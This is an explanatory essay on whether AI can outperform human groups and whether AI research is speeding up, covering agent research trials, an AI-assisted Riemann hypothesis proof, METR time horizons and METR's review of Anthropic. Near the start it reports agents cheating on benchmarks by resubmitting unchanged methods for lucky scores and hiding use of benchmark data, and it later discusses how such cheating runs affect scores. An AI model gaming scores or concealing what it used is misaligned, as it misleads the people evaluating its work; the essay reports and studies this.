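The researchers also didn't work as a team. They contributed separate ideas, while the agents read one another's results and built on one another's code, so if anything the study compared a group of AIs with individual people. It does show that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. The agents also didn't seem to need human direction, since thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own.

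An agent can also cheat to raise its score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of benchmark data.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that has no such score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of AI usage and access to chips for experiments. One of the researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

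Both reviewers rejected the AI papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak experiments and stuck with something less interesting.

One agent was supposed to design a method for detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and used most of the remaining 110 hours to argue that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

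Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

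The experiment also had no human comparison group. The original papers took months, and nobody gave other researchers six days to answer the same question. Those researchers might have failed too. The experiment therefore shows that these agents fell short of publishable research, but not how they compare with people working under the same limits.

It may be hard to tell whether an AI or people did better when nobody can score the work reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many vague tasks on which an AI's output could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. An AI could seem to outperform human researchers on such work only because its mistakes are harder to find.

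### Mathematics that nobody had finished

AI has now solved a problem that the entire field of mathematics had failed to solve. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step.

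The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checking programs to guard against an error in any one of them, and confirmed that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis rather than a slightly different statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

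The certificate covers only the original hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. That acceptance may take time, because no human, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet.

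This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can outdo a human group, if all the mathematicians who had worked on the problem over 167 years count as a group. But Alpöge spent about six weeks on the project and steered Claude toward promising approaches, though he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof also builds on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean.

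Human mathematicians may also have been getting close. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof after nearly 12 years of work without AI. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his former doctoral advisor, Brian Conrad, found the draft credible.

AI has also helped to solve hundreds of other long-standing open problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. On October 6, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but an important step toward it. Mathematicians still have thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to examine, so it is too early to count all of those problems as solved.

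### What a test against an organization would measure

None of these tests pitted AI against a working organization. Most were also short. The persuasion chats lasted minutes, the researchers studying AI faults gave their agents two days per fault, and Kirgis and colleagues allowed six days. The forecasting questions ran for months, but pooling forecasts takes far less coordination than running a company.

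Most of the tests also gave the AI a well-defined task. Organizations have to decide which problems deserve attention, notice when a plan has stopped working, and deal with people who want different things. The two rejected papers suggest that AI was still weak at the first two in mid-2026, even when it was given the research question.

Harder exam questions won't fill this gap. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Kirgis and colleagues point out that language models have saturated technically difficult benchmarks in software engineering but not SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. A near-perfect score may therefore reflect the benchmark itself more than a system's ability in the profession it represents.

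A proper test would need an organization that handles many similar cases, so that an AI and the staff could take comparable shares of the work. The medicines agency from earlier, for example, could spend a year assigning new drug applications at random to its usual teams or to an AI system. Independent experts would judge the decisions without knowing which side had made them. The main measures would be how many applications each side completed, what they cost, and how often each side approved a harmful drug or rejected a useful one. Some of those mistakes would take years to discover, so the agency would have to keep counting them after the trial ended.

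The trial would also need a third group, in which staff use AI. Without it, the trial couldn't show whether the AI beats the agency only as it works today or also at its best. Human forecasters already use AI for their research, and an organization facing a serious competitor would do the same.

If officials rescue the AI whenever it gets stuck, the result belongs partly to them, so the trial would also have to log every intervention and include its cost. It would need to record how many chips the AI used, since a shortage of chips could keep the AI from taking over all the work.

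Prepared cases would still leave out much of what an agency does. The trial should therefore include disruptions, such as a sudden drug shortage or a manufacturer that hides data, and record how long each side takes to notice and respond. For factory inspections, the AI could direct human inspectors, but the trial would then be testing a combination of humans and AI.

In the safest version, the AI would make decisions alongside the agency, but only the agency's would take effect. That would protect patients, but companies would never respond to the AI's decisions, appeal them or try to exploit its weaknesses. A live trial would capture those reactions but could cause harm. Either test would cover only one agency, so a win there would be weak evidence about whether AI could outperform an army or a car manufacturer.

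## Measured trends and what they project

The tests above compare AI with people at one moment. To estimate when AI might reach a higher level, forecasters look at how fast its scores have risen. They mostly use METR's time horizon, which tracks how long a task AI can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether an AI can do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as possible and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six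 times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and k controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p = 50%.

An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though agents usually finish several times faster than people. That success rate is an average, and the odds vary by task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

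| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

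The first five values come from a table that METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut sets the trend back by less than six weeks.

The last value, the working week, is less certain because it comes from a press account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites another outlet. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20 and uses a new set of tasks, so its values may not be comparable with the older ones.

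METR found in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for the November update.

Part of the difference between these numbers comes from the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the original GPT-4's measured horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper although the models hadn't changed.

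### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so it can still be used to distinguish models after some of the benchmarks are saturated. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. Models can therefore be compared on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

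GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by roughly 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year, so the rate has hardly changed since. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

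The two measures agree fairly well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. But their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both measures depend heavily on coding and similar skills.

Epoch AI warns that the faster progress may not extend to other kinds of work. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had too little early data to be sure.

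### Exponential growth and acceleration

Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays the same, and faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking. *Nationalize AI* assumes that AI will continue to accelerate, but whether exponential growth counts as acceleration depends on the units. A horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 gains more hours with each doubling, but the same progress appears as a nearly straight line on the ECI.

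Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure can settle whether AI is improving steadily or accelerating. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but one extra benchmark point can be a small or a huge improvement in ability. A straight line on the ECI therefore doesn't prove steady improvement, and a curve in hours doesn't prove acceleration.

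Changes in the rate of progress on a given measure are easier to identify. Progress on both measures sped up around 2024. Since then the ECI has risen steadily, and the newest doubling time for horizons, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is no shorter than the 89 days METR found in January. METR also found that an exponential curve fit the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. The public trends therefore support continued progress and one lasting increase in speed, but not progress that keeps getting faster.

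A second increase may have begun at Anthropic, whose internal version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026)

Todd describes a reason to expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Once an AI can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks that take weeks, the same skills might be enough for tasks that take months. A reader of his post objected that junior software developers who can build a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a large project for years. If longer projects require new skills, horizon growth might not speed up in this way.

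### A projection to a working year

If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold from its March 2026 level of 16 hours to reach a full working year. That takes about seven doublings, so the date depends mostly on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 17-fold | Late 2027 |
| 4 months (later readings) | 8-fold | Mid-2028 |
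| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.6-fold | Late 2029 |

The starting point matters less. Sixteen hours was a lower bound, and Todd guessed from other scores that Mythos Preview's real horizon was around 40 hours. Starting from 40 hours would remove 1.3 doublings and bring the middle date forward by about five months. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week in September 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives a date around May 2028.

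These dates are for an AI that succeeds half the time at year-long tasks like METR's. An employer could not rely on it to finish a given project. It would also not be superintelligent, since the horizon measures how long tasks take competent professionals and doesn't test for work that the best professionals could never do.

METR's time-horizon scale also has no point at which AI becomes more capable than a group. A company of ten thousand people does ten thousand person-years of work each year, but METR doesn't count work as one long task if people could easily split it up. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. An AI could therefore have a year-long horizon and still be unable to coordinate a large organization.

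### How much the horizon says about real work

Even the current values are uncertain at the upper end. The January suite had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, which is about two doublings, or eight months of progress at the four-month rate. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes longer tasks, but these take people weeks, so timing enough of them is slow and expensive.

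The results also depend on how METR treats cheating. It uses software and human reviewers to find suspicious runs and can change their scores. Suppose an agent passes 20 of 30 runs on tasks of a certain length, but cheats in 6 of the 20. Its success rate is 67% if METR counts those 6 runs as passes, 47% if it counts them as failures and 58% if it leaves them out. The 50% horizon would be shorter than the length of those tasks if METR counts the 6 runs as failures, and longer otherwise.

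The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for 50% success, a little above the corrected value, but at one hour for 80%. If the curve has the same shape at higher success rates, the 90% horizon would be about 13 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so requiring more reliability may only delay the milestones. A 14-fold gap is nearly four doublings, or about 15 months at the four-month rate. If the gap stayed the same, an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon at 50% success would have an 80% horizon of about three and a half working weeks.

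METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR found that AI did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. The people METR timed were also new to the tasks, and someone who already knows a project might do the same work much faster. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire.

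Naam argues that this gap makes forecasts based on METR's chart badly wrong. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's work with AI. He puts the 80% horizon on those real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

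OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these four numbers puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The calculation is rough, since both 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. It suggests that Naam is right that reliability is improving slowly, but that the length of task agents can complete half the time has grown almost as fast as on METR's chart.

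Models lag further behind on work that requires judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

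### What could slow the trend

Progress so far has depended on rapidly growing computing power, which requires electricity, chips and money. If a developer's largest data center used one gigawatt and its power needs doubled every year, it would need 32 gigawatts after five years, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. Developers can spread the load over many sites and use more efficient chips, but power plants and grid connections often take years to build.

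Chips already seem scarce. Todd notes that the price of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose by 30% in four months. He thinks this could be a brief spike in demand or the start of a lasting rise. Higher prices make experiments and training more expensive, though they also encourage companies to build more chip factories and data centers.

Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, but revenue is growing fast enough to support further increases for now. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He doubts that Anthropic can keep up its recent growth, partly because there isn't enough computing power to serve customers.

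Some recent gains may also be hard to repeat. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times as large. Two more increases of that size would make a model 25 times as large as Mythos Preview.

Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the success or failure of their own attempts, may face a similar limit. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning without buying any chips. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months shows no clear slowdown yet.

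Ord also expects AI progress to show "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power. If horizons doubled every four months until the end of 2026 and then every 196 days, as in the slower trend from 2019 onwards, the 2,000-hour horizon would arrive around May 2029 instead of mid-2028, about ten months later. Growth would have to slow far more than that, or stop, to delay the milestone by decades.

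## Evidence from inside the AI companies

The public trends describe models that people outside the companies can use. AI companies also keep stronger models for their own work, so progress could speed up inside a company months before anyone else notices. To check whether this was happening at Anthropic, METR's staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

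### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and analyzed internal records. According to the list Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these records included benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcount, spending on AI agents, the computing power used for different kinds of training, and surveys of how much AI helps each team. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

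METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which can include unreleased Anthropic models. Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026, and Rodriguez describes them as better than anything the public has seen.

Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

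METR's team had thought that diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power would make a large acceleration surprising. That makes it less likely that the team saw one because it expected to, although some members still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it also did so before the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now causes about 80% of it. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase.

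METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, which makes the history harder to explain. If the pace has been about twice as fast ever since, those causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew. The effect of a one-time breakthrough could fade like that, but it would be a coincidence if it faded just as AI's contribution grew. The alternative is that the pace has varied more than a single straight line can show.

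AI contributes mostly by helping human researchers. On its own, it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life". Anthropic therefore doesn't yet have a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). METR's evidence is about a group of people who use AI, and it doesn't show that AI can outperform such a group.

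METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### How much the estimate depends on the method

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved an estimate if the method is sound. It doesn't account for the choice of method, which matters a lot here.

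| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, with other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3–3) |

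The fall to 1.4 is the most important difference, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists it among the assessment's main limitations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including competitors' models in the comparison could hide some of Anthropic's real progress.

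Anthropic may also have been catching up. It had previously lagged on the ECI, so Todd suggested this explanation in the spring, when Mythos Preview scored unusually well. A company that starts the year 12 months behind the leaders and ends it level with them makes two years of progress in one, even if the leaders don't speed up.

METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20% faster, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The estimate may also be too high because the AECI consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check.

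The estimate could also be too low. METR notes that the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Models already score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so those benchmarks could miss further gains.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is also missing.

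Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the central claim. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much".

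Zvi thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR did say the hidden evidence informed its conclusions most. But it also said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and can only do this kind of work if they give it access. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized the redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, though the speed-up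 estimate doesn't depend on that check.

It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research is speeding up. But Anthropic has also said it will have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time progress doubles.

A government could answer some of these questions without nationalizing an AI company. Zvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks lawmakers should ask for the full report.

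### How a doubling implies a tenfold gain in labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works out how much more. She is on METR's staff but took no part in the assessment and read only the public version.

Her first step separates software from hardware. A model's overall capability depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The growth rates of the two add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to provide all of the acceleration. Let s be software's share of earlier progress. To double the total, software progress has to become x times as fast, where

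x = 1 + 1/s

x is 3 if software provided half of earlier progress and 2.5 if it provided two thirds. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Counting only the 80% of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI would put x between 2.2 and 2.6.

The second step accounts for experiments. Cotra gives labor and computing power equal weight, so software progress in her model is proportional to the square root of labor. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labor.

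The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Companies used to keep progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but hiring doesn't speed up to match. The labor uplift from AI (how many times faster researchers work with it) therefore has to keep growing to hold the new pace.

Suppose staff and computing power for experiments had each been growing by 50% a year, and software progress is now 2.5 times as fast as before. The uplift needed at the start is 2.5 squared, or about 6. It then has to rise by half every four months, so after four months it is above 9. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed by now is about 10, though she considers this very uncertain.

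The second step is the most fragile. If labor counts for 70% and computing power for 30%, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for research in general, the uplift needed at the start falls from 4–9 to about 2.7–4.8. If extra labor can't replace computing power at all, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, no amount of labor would double the pace. METR's result would count against that model if METR is right about the role of AI.

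### What employees report

Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model said in interviews and informal Slack polls that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this is double what they reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds the result surprisingly close to her own figure of 10.

The match is weak confirmation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who finishes a program in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a training run.

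METR (2026) had already criticized a similar survey in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR also pointed to earlier research in which people misjudged how much AI helped them. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, but the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved enormously since then, though people may still misjudge their own speed.

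Survey results also depend on whether the questions ask about speed or value. In METR's survey of AI users (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, someone might use AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take, but only two of them might be useful.

Code output has a similar problem. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that the extra code implies an uplift of more than a factor of two if it is as good and as concise as the older code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

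Cotra's first two steps also work in reverse. The table assumes that software provided half of earlier progress.

| Labor uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

If employees overestimate their uplift fourfold and the true figure is 3, overall progress would still be 1.4 times as fast. If they are right, it would be 2.2 times as fast. Both results fall within METR's range, so we can't tell from the polls which end of that range is correct. The table also doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, which would lower all the speeds.

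### Anthropic's threshold and its research index

Whether progress has doubled also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models improve. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that to meet the threshold in the July 2026 version, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than something like faster growth in computing power.

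Anthropic's public statements have moved towards this threshold:

- In its August risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- In September, the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi. That left room for a doubling but did not claim one.
- In early November, its filing for the share offering said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

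The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

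In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

She may be right, but METR's estimate doesn't settle the matter. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI helped much, while METR compares it with March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow, as METR says it may have been, progress could be twice as fast as it was then and still fall short of the threshold. McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

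Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude carries out. According to an index it published in September 2026, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends partly on Claude's assessment of itself.

The index can't account for a doubling by itself. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To double the pace, AI must also make people much faster at the work they still lead. This fits what Anthropic told METR about AI's role as an assistant.

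Zvi quotes Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. But the early growth may not continue, because companies tend to automate the easiest work first. Choosing which experiments to run may be among the last tasks they automate.

### OpenAI's claims

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has published claims about its own research, based mainly on its own measurements.

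In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes still needed human intervention. Such an intern is far from a SAR, and OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

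On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol along with *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a document about the models' abilities and risks. It rated Astra High for AI self-improvement, but not Sol. OpenAI calls Astra its first externally released model to reach that level, in a passage Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined High as help equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The rating therefore supports the idea that AI greatly helps researchers, but it doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

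OpenAI has also proposed perplexity, which describes how well a language model predicts text, as a measure that companies could share. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ" and says that it is publishing its own record over time.

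If other companies did the same on the same texts, outsiders could see whether Anthropic's acceleration is part of a wider trend. But predicting text is only indirectly related to doing research, and a company could use reinforcement learning to improve its models' research skills without lowering their perplexity.

### Naam's case against a continuing acceleration

Naam doubts that AI progress is accelerating. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The steady rise of the ECI since 2024 also showed little sign of a new acceleration.

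Anthropic's released models gave mixed evidence as well. By the company's own calculation, its strongest models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend. Anthropic did not intend it to be its strongest model, so its score is weak evidence of the company's limits. Still, someone who saw only these results could reasonably have concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump.

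METR's report has the best evidence on this part of the argument. Progress continued at the faster pace in the newest internal models after Mythos Preview, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute, which weakens the suggestion that Anthropic simply trained one unusually large model.

The report doesn't answer Naam's point about real work, because the AECI measures well-specified tasks and METR is unsure how far its finding extends to messier ones. OpenAI's later figures are more relevant. Its agents' success rates rose enough between March and October that "flat" no longer describes them, though their reliability improved slowly, which is still consistent with Naam's view.

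METR's result for all developers, 1.4, also does not establish how much the field as a whole has sped up. Anthropic could be pulling ahead of its competitors or could have been catching up.

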